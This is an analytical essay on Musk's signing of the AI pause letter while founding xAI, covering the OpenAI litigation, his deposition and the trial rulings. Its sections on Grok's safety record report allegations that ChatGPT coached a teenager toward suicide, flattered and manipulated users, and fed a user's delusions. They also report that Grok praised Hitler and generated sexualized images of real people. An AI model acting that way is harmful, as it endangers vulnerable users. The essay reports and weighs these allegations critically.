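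Musk has a reasonable defense. The letter asked for a pause by all the key actors, and none of them paused. Someone who proposes a pause doesn't have to observe it alone after everyone else has rejected it, and if powerful AI is coming anyway, it may be better for somebody careful to help build it. Just before the July launch, Musk had accused companies such as OpenAI and Google of developing the technology without considering its risks, according to the South China Morning Post. xAI's research plans also included work the letter had called for, such as making models more reliable, harder to attack, and easier for people to supervise.

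But founders of AI labs tend to reason this way. Musk and his co-founders had started OpenAI in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's DeepMind, and by 2023 he thought OpenAI had become one of the dangers. People outside xAI had little way of knowing whether his second attempt would go better. The letter had proposed to address this problem with shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. In the Grok announcement, xAI mentioned neither shared protocols nor outside audits, and promised only to work toward safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

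The letter also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", as Fortune (2023) noted shortly before Grok's release. Musk signed the letter, but he is also a fair example of what the signatories had in mind, since he is a billionaire who decided privately that he was the right person to build AI in a good way.

When Musk's side wanted testimony on the risks of AI at the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said it was "ironic" that he was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite those risks, according to Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues (2026). She kept the testimony out because the trial was not about AI safety, and her remark was not a ruling on whether Musk had been consistent. But the remark was fair, because although xAI did not break the letter's terms, it worked against the letter's purpose from the beginning.

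### A public benefit corporation, for a while

In 2023 Musk had one legal commitment behind his talk of building AI in a good way. xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that xAI's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress toward that goal every year and to publish a report on it.

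The state's register does not show X.AI Corp.'s status as a benefit corporation. It lists the company as a "Domestic Corporation (78)", after the chapter of Nevada law that covers ordinary business corporations. Benefit corporations in Nevada form under the same chapter and then take on extra duties, so the listing does not contradict that status.

Those duties would have done little to carry out the pause letter. A yearly report on social impact does not limit the size of the models the company may train, and its purpose is so broad that its directors could decide that building powerful AI quickly is itself the benefit. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had similar structures, and neither company had paused.

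xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, about a year after Musk announced the company. The change drew so little attention that OpenAI's lawyers still called xAI one in their April 2025 counterclaims.

It later changed from a corporation to a limited liability company. In August 2026 it appeared in a Texas federal court as X.AI LLC, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. By September, after the merger into SpaceX and the name change, SpaceXAI LLC was pursuing a separate antitrust case against OpenAI, Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reported.

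## OpenAI's accusation and Musk's answers under oath, April to September 2025

OpenAI's lawyers gave their account of the pause letter in paragraphs 59 to 63 of the counterclaims they filed on April 9, 2025. They said Musk quietly incorporated xAI in March 2023 and days later backed a "moratorium" on any AI more advanced than GPT-4. A few weeks after that, his personal lawyer demanded internal documents from OpenAI, supposedly to make sure that Microsoft was not exploiting or corrupting it. Musk did not announce that he had an AI company until July.

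In one sentence, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the effect of the moratorium would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up", without addressing what Musk intended. About fifty paragraphs later they went further and alleged that he called for the moratorium "for purposes of stalling" OpenAI and helping his own company. The main evidence of motive they offered in between is from January 2025, almost two years after he signed the letter, when they say he urged investors to stay out of Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture with Oracle and SoftBank.

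OpenAI's lawyers had little evidence about March 2023. They quote Musk's emails from 2017 and 2018, but no email, message or witness about the letter, and the only source they cite in the five paragraphs is a television interview. At the start of the counterclaims, they state that they allege other people's acts "upon information and belief", a standard phrase for things a party believes but has not yet proved. They wrote this five months before Musk's deposition.

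OpenAI's lawyers also made the letter sound more like Musk's own demand than it was. They called the whole request a "moratorium", but FLI used that word for what governments should impose if the labs did not pause. They also attributed the warning about "profound risks to society and humanity" to Musk, who had signed the letter, though FLI's staff wrote it.

### What the accusation was for

OpenAI brought two claims against Musk and xAI, neither of which depends on the letter. The first alleges unfair competition under a California law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second alleges tortious interference, which here means wrongfully disrupting business relationships that would probably have made OpenAI money. OpenAI's lawyers cited its relationships with investors, employees and customers.

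Both claims rest on Musk's $97.375 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The lawyers allege that the offer came without evidence of financing, and that one of its backers admitted on television to committing only $5 million. They say the price was a joke about a character in an Iain Banks novel. OpenAI still had to pay advisers and use its employees' time to respond.

OpenAI's lawyers cited the letter when they asked for an injunction, a court order that would forbid Musk to do such things again. They needed to show that he probably would, so they called the offer the latest episode in a "years-long campaign of harassment" and listed earlier ones, including the letter, the demand for documents and the lawsuit he withdrew in 2024. They left the letter out of another list, of ways the campaign had cost OpenAI money. It could hardly have been included, since no lab paused.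 The letter would also have been a weak basis for a separate claim, because US law generally protects people who ask governments for a policy that would hurt their competitors.

OpenAI wrote on X that Musk's "nonstop actions" were "bad-faith tactics to slow down OpenAI" and take control of leading AI for himself, according to KSL's *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk, claims harassment*.

### What became of the counterclaims

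Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims, and she refused on August 12, 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). Her ruling let the claims go ahead but did not decide whether Musk had harassed anyone.

The judge based her ruling on the publicity around the offer. California's litigation privilege protects what people say in the course of a lawsuit, but she decided that Musk's dealings with the media were too far removed from the courtroom to be covered, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). Swift (2025), in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, also described the surviving counterclaims as being about Musk's decision to share the offer publicly. Neither account mentions the pause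 letter.

According to *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk*, the judge also divided the case into two parts and left OpenAI's counterclaims for the second, because they concerned events later than the ones Musk was suing over. At the end of August, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, temporarily blocked OpenAI from gathering more evidence about the offer. The central subject of the counterclaims was therefore largely off limits when OpenAI's side questioned Musk the following month. The letter was still worth asking about because it bore on Musk's honesty and motives in his own lawsuit.

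The jury that rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 considered only his claims, so OpenAI's remained undecided. The jury took two hours to decide that he had missed the three-year time limit, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk's antitrust claims were also unresolved. In July he won an order that could lead the court to consider them, according to Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*.

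Musk formally answered the counterclaims in August 2026. He responded to 127 allegations, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). The counterclaims have 127 paragraphs. Federal rules require a defendant to admit each allegation, deny it, or say that he does not know enough to do either. Musk denied, for example, that he had been "incensed" during the founders' dispute over control. MLex's summary does not give his responses to the five paragraphs about xAI and the letter. He could not easily dispute that he incorporated xAI in March 2023 and announced it in July, but he could readily dispute that he incorporated it in secret or signed the letter to stall OpenAI.

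Musk also pleaded unclean hands, the same defense OpenAI had used against him. By then the counterclaims were sixteen months old, and no jury had heard them.

### Musk's answers in the deposition

Musk's lawyers had made his worries about AI part of the case when they wrote in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) that Altman had deceived him by preying on his "humanitarian concern about the dangers posed by AI". OpenAI's lawyers could therefore reasonably ask how deep that concern went and what else Musk had wanted.

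Musk gave the deposition on video in September 2025, according to Particle's *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides*. Asked why he signed the letter, Musk said that "it seemed like a good idea", Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI's safety record in deposition, defends xAI's Grok* reported. He said he had wanted to urge caution and have AI safety prioritized, and he denied that his new company was the reason. During the same line of questioning, he said that nobody had committed suicide because of Grok, according to poweredbyai.app's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'* (2026).

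All of these answers come from press excerpts, which don't show who asked the questions, how they were worded, or whether the lawyer pressed Musk further. Seven lawyers from Morrison & Foerster and Wachtell Lipton are named on OpenAI's counterclaims. One of them, Savitt, cross-examined Musk at the trial, but lead trial lawyers often leave depositions to colleagues. Microsoft was also a defendant, and its lawyers could have asked questions too.

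How much a "no" from Musk would rule out depends on how the lawyer worded the question. If asked whether he signed because he had just started xAI, Musk could truthfully say no if he also had another reason. A "no" to whether xAI had played any part in the decision would rule out much more. It would also help to know whether anyone asked what xAI was doing that month, such as whether Musk had begun to hire people or buy chips for it.

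Particle reported that Musk acknowledged in the deposition that he had given OpenAI about $44.8 million. The passage that Savitt later read to the jury put the sum at $38 million in strict monetary terms. Both figures may be right if the larger one includes non-cash gifts, but the figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

Musk's answer, "It seemed like a good idea," explains little, because someone who hoped to hold up a competitor would also have thought the letter a good idea. His denial about xAI is more informative, and he gave it under oath, but it would be very hard to prove him wrong about his own motive.

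The answer suggests that he signed without much thought, which would be in character. In deposition testimony that came up at the trial, Musk said several times that he didn't think he had read, or looked closely at, a term sheet for OpenAI's for-profit arm that Altman sent him in 2018. TechYes noted that it was apparently four pages long. If he gave the pause letter the same attention, it is harder to see his signature as a step in a careful plan or as a considered endorsement of everything FLI asked for.

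Musk's denial contradicts only the later allegation that helping xAI was the purpose. It is consistent with the sentence in paragraph 60, because a pause might have helped xAI even if he never thought of that.

### What a pause would have been worth to xAI

Stalling could explain Musk's signature only if a pause would have helped xAI and he thought there was some chance of getting one.

In March 2023 xAI needed researchers, chips, data and money, and it could have spent the next six months gathering them whether or not OpenAI paused. A pause would have kept its competitor from advancing in the meantime. xAI took seventeen months from GPT-4's release to announce a model it considered better, so six months would have been a substantial head start.

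But xAI would have gained six months only if OpenAI had lost six months of progress, and the real delay might have been much shorter. If Altman was right that GPT-5 was still some way off, the pause would mostly have prevented smaller steps, such as further training to make GPT-4 stronger, and the letter did not make clear whether it covered those. OpenAI could also have kept ordering chips for the next model.

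A pause could also have helped xAI less directly. Researchers who could not work on their lab's most ambitious project might have been more open to an offer from a startup, and investors might have seen more hope for a latecomer if the leader had stopped. Nobody can measure these effects, but they might have mattered more than the gap between models because xAI was about to hire its first staff and ask investors for money.

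A longer pause would have suited Musk less well. OpenAI's lawyers say he wanted to take the technological lead, and a moratorium fixed at GPT-4's level would have let xAI catch up with OpenAI but never pass it. xAI would have benefited most from a pause that ended when it caught up, but Musk had no way to arrange that. The letter he signed also called for outside audits and new regulators, which would have burdened a company with a handful of employees more than Google.

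Google, Anthropic and Meta stood to gain more from a pause than xAI did. All three already had language models, and the staff and computing power to improve them, so they could have started catching up with GPT-4 immediately. OpenAI's lawyers partly concede this when they write that "all others" would have caught up. They then name Musk as the main beneficiary without explaining why, even though he was further behind than any of these companies.

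If Musk mainly wanted to win the AI race, he had reason to hesitate before giving Google six months to catch up. In an email from his time at OpenAI, which the lawyers quote, he warned that without dramatic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". This does not rule out the stalling claim, because Google would also have had to stop at GPT-4's level.

Musk's prediction that the leading developers would ignore the letter also raises doubt about whether he expected a pause. If he gave a full six-month pause a 1% chance, the expected delay to OpenAI from his signature was less than two days, even if the pause depended entirely on his signing. At 5%, it was about nine days. Signing had almost no downside for him, so even two days might have been worth having, but that is a weak reason to sign.

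The same arithmetic applies to the motive Musk gave. If he signed to get a pause for everybody's safety, he expected less than two days of pause. His testimony avoids this problem, because a person can urge caution without expecting anyone to listen.

A competitor could also have benefited from the letter even though it failed. The letter named GPT-4 as the limit labs should not exceed, and signing it put Musk in the headlines as someone worried about that model. By mid-May 2023 he was criticizing OpenAI on CNBC. If he did want to use the letter against OpenAI, damaging its reputation was a more realistic aim than delaying its next model. OpenAI's lawyers accused him of many attacks on its reputation, but they presented the letter as an attempt to stall the company, which is less plausible.

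### His warnings before 2023

Musk's best evidence is what he said and did about AI before he founded xAI in 2023, because he cannot have invented it to help that company. In 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. He gave FLI $10 million early the next year, before OpenAI existed, and in 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that regulators should act on AI before something went wrong.

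Although Musk feared AI, he mostly pushed OpenAI to move faster. His co-founders proposed raising an initial $100 million, but he insisted that they announce $1 billion. In August 2017, when OpenAI's system beat one of the world's best players at the video game Dota, he called the win the "triggering event" for the company's next step. At the last staff meeting he attended, in 2018, he said OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year and encouraged it to raise the money however it could. OpenAI's lawyers chose these examples to make him look bad, and he thought at the time that OpenAI was losing to Google.

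Musk was still friendly toward OpenAI some years after leaving it. When GitHub built OpenAI's coding model into Copilot, a tool that helps programmers write software, he wrote "Nice work by OpenAI".

Until 2023, Musk usually responded to the danger of AI by asking for regulation while trying to build it before Google did. He first asked the leading labs to stop when OpenAI was ahead and he no longer had any say in how it was run. This is a better argument for OpenAI than the few days or weeks between the incorporation and the signature, because it is based on how his position changed over eight years.

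Musk could reasonably reply, though, that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed many people's minds about how fast AI was moving. Bengio, who had spent his career advancing the technology, also called for a pause that month, and he had no competing lab to protect. Musk's change of position looks suspicious partly because of xAI, and the same change in someone without a company would look like a response to the news.

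### Whether he should have disclosed xAI

Musk's reasons for signing do not affect whether he should have disclosed his company. FLI listed him as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, so someone reading the list could not have known that he was also the sole director of a new AI company.

No law required him to mention it in a public letter. But the argument for disclosure applies even if he acted in good faith. Scientific journals ask all researchers to declare their financial interests, because readers can't check anyone's motives but can at least take a declared interest into account.

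On the day in 2019 when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, Musk asked Altman to make clear to others that he had "no financial interest" in it, according to OpenAI's counterclaims. He thought then that people should know he had nothing to gain. When he signed the pause letter in March 2023, he didn't tell them that he now had something to gain.

In Musk's defense, founders often keep a company quiet while they look for staff and investors, and his silence was short, since his plans were public by the end of April 2023. He may even have kept quiet to help the letter, since an announcement would have changed the headlines. If so, he miscalculated, because critics paid more attention to the company after discovering it themselves. He could have mentioned xAI next to his signature, or left the signing to the hundreds of people who had no such conflict.

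Musk's silence about xAI was harder to defend a few weeks later, when his lawyer demanded OpenAI's documents. OpenAI had to decide whether to hand over confidential papers, while FLI's readers only had to form an opinion of a public appeal. OpenAI would have wanted to know whether the worried former donor was also a competitor. If its one-sided account of that conversation is accurate, Musk's side should have mentioned xAI.

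Musk's silence about his company is only weak evidence of why he signed. Someone trying to stall OpenAI would have kept quiet, but so would many founders who didn't yet have a product to show.

### Whether he could have had both motives

Musk could have had more than one reason for signing the letter, though he and OpenAI's lawyers both talk as if he must have had only one. His motives were already mixed in 2017, when he was asking the governors for regulation. In negotiations that year, according to OpenAI's lawyers, he told Brockman and Sutskever that he needed the largest share of the new company because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. Wanting money and control did not stop him from worrying about AI then.

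Musk would very probably have signed the letter even if he had owned no AI company in March 2023. He had advised and funded FLI, and he had been giving similar warnings for almost nine years. In that sense xAI was not the reason he signed, and his denial is believable.

Musk would have been much less likely to sign if he had owned the leading lab and a pause would have stopped his own next model. He did not ask OpenAI to slow down when he was co-chair of its board, and none of the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the letter. Musk could be sincere about the danger and still find it easier to call for a pause because he had no model to give up, and he may not have noticed how convenient that was. OpenAI's lawyers would have learned more by asking whether he would have signed if xAI had been in the lead.

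## Musk's claim that Grok is safer than ChatGPT

While a lawyer was questioning him about the letter, Musk said, "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok, but apparently they have because of ChatGPT," TechCrunch reported. The Hans India's *Musk Accuses OpenAI of Safety Lapses, Says Grok Has 'Cleaner Track Record'* links the remark to the lawsuits against OpenAI.

The remark doesn't explain why Musk signed the letter, since Grok did not exist in March 2023 and its safety record cannot have been a reason. He was comparing two products, which was easier for him than discussing his own motive because a family had just sued OpenAI over their son's death. The comparison is at best indirect evidence about the letter. If xAI had built a clearly safer chatbot, that would suggest Musk took the dangers of AI seriously, and so perhaps that he meant what he signed.

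### What was known in September 2025

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April. They alleged that ChatGPT had cut him off from the people he loved and become his suicide coach, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), which called the suit the first of its kind against OpenAI. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, Fortune (2025) reported.

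OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the suit. On September 16, hours before Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing, it promised new safeguards for teenagers. These included efforts to detect users under 18 and a way for parents to set hours when a teenager could not use ChatGPT (O'Brien, 2025, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach'*). Child advocacy groups said this was not enough.

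In 2024 Megan Garcia had already brought a similar case against Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge let most of the family's claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The ruling did not decide whether the app had caused the boy's death.

When Musk said people had apparently died because of ChatGPT, he was relying on an allegation a few weeks old, so "apparently" was a fair qualifier. He did not qualify his claim about Grok, though he could have known only that nobody had reported a death linked to it. That same month, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how chatbots that act as companions might harm children and teenagers. The companies it wrote to included xAI and OpenAI.

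Musk's remark about ChatGPT has a stronger connection to the letter than the one he seems to have drawn. The Raines' lawyer told Fortune that their case would test whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous version of ChatGPT to win the AI race. The letter had warned about such a race. Without mentioning Grok, Musk could have said that this was the kind of thing he had feared.

### The lawsuits since then

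Families and former users have since filed many more suits. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven in one day on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers claimed that OpenAI released its model GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated users (Fortune, 2025). In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself (Fortune, 2025).

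A California judge agreed in early February 2026 to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Musk's deposition became public that month, so people who read his remark then knew of many more cases than he could have when he made it. By December the group had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

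Google has faced a similar lawsuit. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reported that a father sued the company in March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. No comparable suit over a death linked to Grok appears to be public.

The courts have mostly dealt with procedure so far. On April 13, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to throw out a suit filed on behalf of Adams's son. OpenAI had argued that the family was improperly suing over the same deaths in two courts, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg did not rule on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

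A larger legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable for an injury even if it took reasonable care, while someone suing over a service generally has to prove carelessness. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. The families say its design is defective because it put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have usually treated software as a service, so OpenAI has a serious argument. But a ruling on this question would only settle which rules apply, not whether OpenAI was negligent or whether ChatGPT caused a death.

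Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They say its nonprofit status, which it has largely abandoned, was part of a false show of safety. Musk also complained in his own suit that OpenAI had abandoned that status.

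### How much a clean record is worth

ChatGPT had far more users than Grok, so even if the two were equally dangerous, the first reported death would probably have been linked to ChatGPT.

Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. In January 2026, xAI reported about 600 million monthly users for X and Grok combined. Outside estimates for Grok alone were in the tens of millions a month, and this section assumes 40 million. That assumption is generous to Musk, because a monthly count is larger than a weekly one and a clean record would be more impressive with more users.

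Grok had 40 million of the two chatbots' 840 million users, or one in 21. If every user faced the same risk, any one case would have a 1/21 chance of involving Grok and a 20/21 chance of involving ChatGPT. The chance that none of *n* independent cases involved Grok would then be (20/21)ⁿ.

In September 2025 there was one suit of this kind against OpenAI, so *n* was 1. If Grok was as dangerous as ChatGPT, the chance that it would have a clean record was 95%. If Grok was perfectly safe, the chance was 100%. These chances are so close that Musk's observation was only weak evidence that Grok was safer.

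The table below gives the chance that Grok would have no cases, using other numbers of users and cases. The five cases are Adam Raine's and the four suicides in the November suits. The last two columns count every coordinated suit.

| Grok users | 1 case (Sept. 2025) | 5 cases (Nov. 2025) | 12 cases (Feb. 2026) | 33 cases (Dec. 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 98% | 91% | 79% | 52% |
| 40 million | 95% | 78% | 56% | 20% |
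| 80 million | 91% | 62% | 32% | 4% |

The bottom row also applies if Grok had 40 million users and was twice as dangerous as ChatGPT. Grok would still have had a 91% chance of a clean record when Musk testified.

The remark would be better evidence today, since a 4% or even a 20% chance is low enough to take seriously. But the last column overstates the evidence. Some of the 33 suits are about people who survived. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of the plaintiffs, says its October filings include claims over mental health harms as well as a death. The cases are also not independent, because a few legal groups bring many of them, and a firm that has learned how to sue OpenAI will find it easier to do so again than to sue a different company. The user numbers in the table are from late 2025, and both products have changed since.

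Equal risk per user is only a starting assumption, because people use the two chatbots differently. Adam Raine began with homework and ended up in long private conversations. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, also began with schoolwork, according to his family's suit. Much of Grok's use is public, with people on X asking it to explain or check a post. Someone who does this once a week has much less exposure than someone who confides in a chatbot every night. If fewer of Grok's users are teenagers or confide in it, Grok could have fewer deaths per user without being better designed. Users who do confide in Grok might also be at greater risk than similar ChatGPT users, and nobody can tell from a count of lawsuits whether either is true.

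A death can also be counted only if someone discovers its connection to a chatbot. Relatives need to get into a phone or an account, read the conversations and connect them with the death. Lebanese investigators examined Mathias's devices, and his family say they heard nothing for three months. After the publicity about the Raines, a grieving parent might well think to check a child's ChatGPT history, but perhaps not their Grok history.

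Ordinary suicide rates make Musk's "nobody" even harder to support. The World Health Organization counts more than 720,000 suicides a year, or about 9 for every 100,000 people. At that rate, about 3,600 of 40 million Grok users would die by suicide in a year even if Grok had no effect on anyone, and Musk could not know that it had played no part in any of those deaths. About 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would likewise die by suicide in a year for unrelated reasons, so the fact that a person used a chatbot before dying does not show that it contributed. The families' cases against OpenAI depend on what ChatGPT wrote to the particular people who died, which a jury can examine.

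### Grok's own record

Musk judged safety by suicides, the measure on which Grok looked best. In July 2025, two months before the deposition, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI apologized. In April 2026, Axios reported, Savitt suggested to Musk that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist content. Musk replied that reading something racist or sexist doesn't make a person racist or sexist.

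Grok's worst known safety failure came after the deposition. In December 2025, xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. By January, people were using them to make realistic fake sexual images of real people, mostly women, and researchers warned that some of the images appeared to show children. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok and that other countries opened or widened investigations. xAI then stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images.

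Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026, under their consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. He says that limiting the tools to paying users merely made the abuse profitable. He also says that X misled the public in January about its fixes, because people could still make the images in Grok's separate app and on its website.

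Both suits rely heavily on news reports. But Jones also cites instructions the company published for Grok, which he says told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and put few limits on sexual content. This evidence is harder to dismiss because it would show what the company chose, not only what some users managed to do.

New Mexico sued on December 1 and named Musk personally. It alleges that Grok generated dozens of sexual images of adults and children from the state, and that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants beforehand, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). The state's announcement doesn't date those warnings, which matters because a company that ignored its own testers is more to blame than one surprised by its users. In a separate private suit from August, the plaintiffs allege that xAI trained Grok on confirmed child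 abuse material, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Accused of Ingesting Real Child Abuse Material* (2026).

The three states' cases are days or weeks old, and their claims remain allegations. There is little dispute that Grok produced such images, but the company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" who misused the tool. It says it promptly tightened its protections, and that it acts against users who try to break them and reports them to the police.

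In June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company in California, claiming that he had repeatedly told his supervisors it was neglecting safety while developing Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that his concerns included discriminatory bias. Musk gave his deposition in the same month as the firing, so if Kim is right, Musk was praising Grok's record under oath at about the time xAI fired an engineer for raising safety concerns. But Kim stands to benefit from the lawsuit, and nothing public shows that Musk knew about him.

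At trial, Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the questioning, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

### How outside experts graded the two companies

FLI asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. In July 2025, two months before the deposition, its AI Safety Index gave OpenAI a C and xAI a D. In December 2025 OpenAI rose to a C+, and xAI got another D. FLI had no obvious reason to be unfair to Musk, who had advised it, donated to it and signed its letter.

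These grades are better evidence of how carefully each company works than Musk's remark about suicide, because the panel judged both companies by the same criteria. They don't measure how many people each chatbot harms. The index covers things such as how a company assesses dangerous abilities, what it publishes and whether it has a plan for controlling much more powerful systems. These are close to what the pause letter asked for, and Musk's company did worse on them than OpenAI.

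xAI did have a written safety policy by then. It published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, the month before he testified. The framework deals mainly with catastrophic misuse, such as help with making biological weapons, and with the danger of losing control of a model. Musk could have pointed to it as a sign that he still cared about the risks in the letter, which would have been more relevant to the question than a comparison of suicides.

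## How the letter was used in court, February to May 2026

Musk's deposition answers about the pause letter were not public for about five months. TechCrunch reported on them on February 27, 2026, US time, in a story that poweredbyai.app reproduced. Bizz Buzz wrote the next day that the deposition had become public that week. Both sides were then disputing motions in limine.

### Which filing carried the transcript

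It is not certain which filing made the transcript public. The most likely is Musk's third motion in limine, in which he asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep the jury from hearing about xAI's business and competitive practices, the February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets, and Grok. His lawyers attached deposition testimony to that motion, and his answers about the letter and Grok would have been relevant to it.

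But Particle's summary of the transcript includes how much Musk said he donated and his criticism of OpenAI's commercial partnerships, neither of which has much to do with xAI. Reporters may therefore have had more of the transcript than that motion required, or a different filing. OpenAI's and Microsoft's lawyers were also filing motions and could have attached the same testimony.

Particle also wrote that a court released the transcript. But Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on the sealing requests that came with the motions until March 25, almost four weeks after the press had the transcript.

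### What the jury could hear about xAI

Gonzalez Rogers discussed the motions with the lawyers on March 13 and ruled on them on March 25, in a twelve-page order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On Musk's third motion, she wrote that his involvement in xAI was "highly relevant to this case", particularly the company's corporate structure and how far it competed with OpenAI. She therefore allowed evidence that bore on his credibility and finances, but not a "mini-trial" about the nuances of xAI's articles of incorporation.

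OpenAI's lawyers could therefore tell the jury that Musk had founded a for-profit competitor in March 2023, but they could not go into detail about what Nevada law requires of a benefit corporation. This limit had little effect on their use of the letter, because the only relevant part of xAI's paperwork was the date.

She also rejected Musk's argument that testimony about xAI was irrelevant and would unfairly turn jurors against him. She declined to exclude the deposition testimony and exhibits attached to the motion, but only "on those grounds", so his lawyers could still object to a particular answer for some other reason.

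Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value. Wazzan based this on Musk's share of the early donations, the stake the founders had proposed for him in 2017, his non-monetary contributions, and his current stake in xAI. Because the damages calculation relied partly on the xAI stake, it was harder for Musk to argue that xAI was irrelevant when OpenAI's lawyers wanted to ask about it.

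Gonzalez Rogers did not mention the pause letter in her order, but two of her other rulings help explain why Savitt could ask about it. Musk had asked her to exclude evidence of his political activities. She refused to exclude evidence that he had tried to use political power to harm competitors like OpenAI, and gave Stargate as an example. OpenAI's lawyers had described the letter as an earlier attempt to hold the company back, and it did call for governments to step in if the labs would not pause.

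In her second ruling, Gonzalez Rogers decided that lawyers could question Helen Toner about her own words in an article on AI regulation. Toner and Tasha McCauley, both former OpenAI directors, had written it for The Economist. The judge did not allow testimony that repeated a Wall Street Journal article by somebody else, because it was hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. She told the parties to take the same approach to other disputes. Musk did not write the pause letter, but he signed it, and federal rules generally let a party use a statement that its opponent has adopted.

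The judge also allowed for her rulings to change during the trial. If one side "opened the door" by raising a subject, the other could ask her to reconsider with the jury out of the room. Lawyers could also ask to use excluded evidence to challenge a witness's honesty. This was a risk for Musk, who wanted to talk about safety and had his own AI company.

### Stuart Russell's opinions

Musk's expert on AI safety, Stuart Russell, had also signed the pause letter, after FLI consulted him on the draft. Russell prepared four opinions for the trial:

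1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without investment and more progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, despite the risks.
4. If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

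Most of this resembles the letter. The third opinion is a drier version of FLI's complaint about an out-of-control race.

OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to exclude Russell's testimony as irrelevant. Russell had offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices, but Gonzalez Rogers disagreed with the lawyers. She thought general evidence about the technology's risks could help the jury consider whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. The lawyers also said that Russell's third opinion rested only on his word and an anonymous news article. She answered that he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and had cited evidence of massive private investment.

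She allowed the first three opinions and excluded the fourth, in which Russell cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. OpenAI's lawyers objected that he had not analyzed the estimates himself, and Musk's side confirmed at the March 13 conference that he did not adopt them as his own. An expert may not simply pass on what others have said, and the judge thought the danger that such numbers would unfairly sway jurors substantially outweighed their value as evidence.

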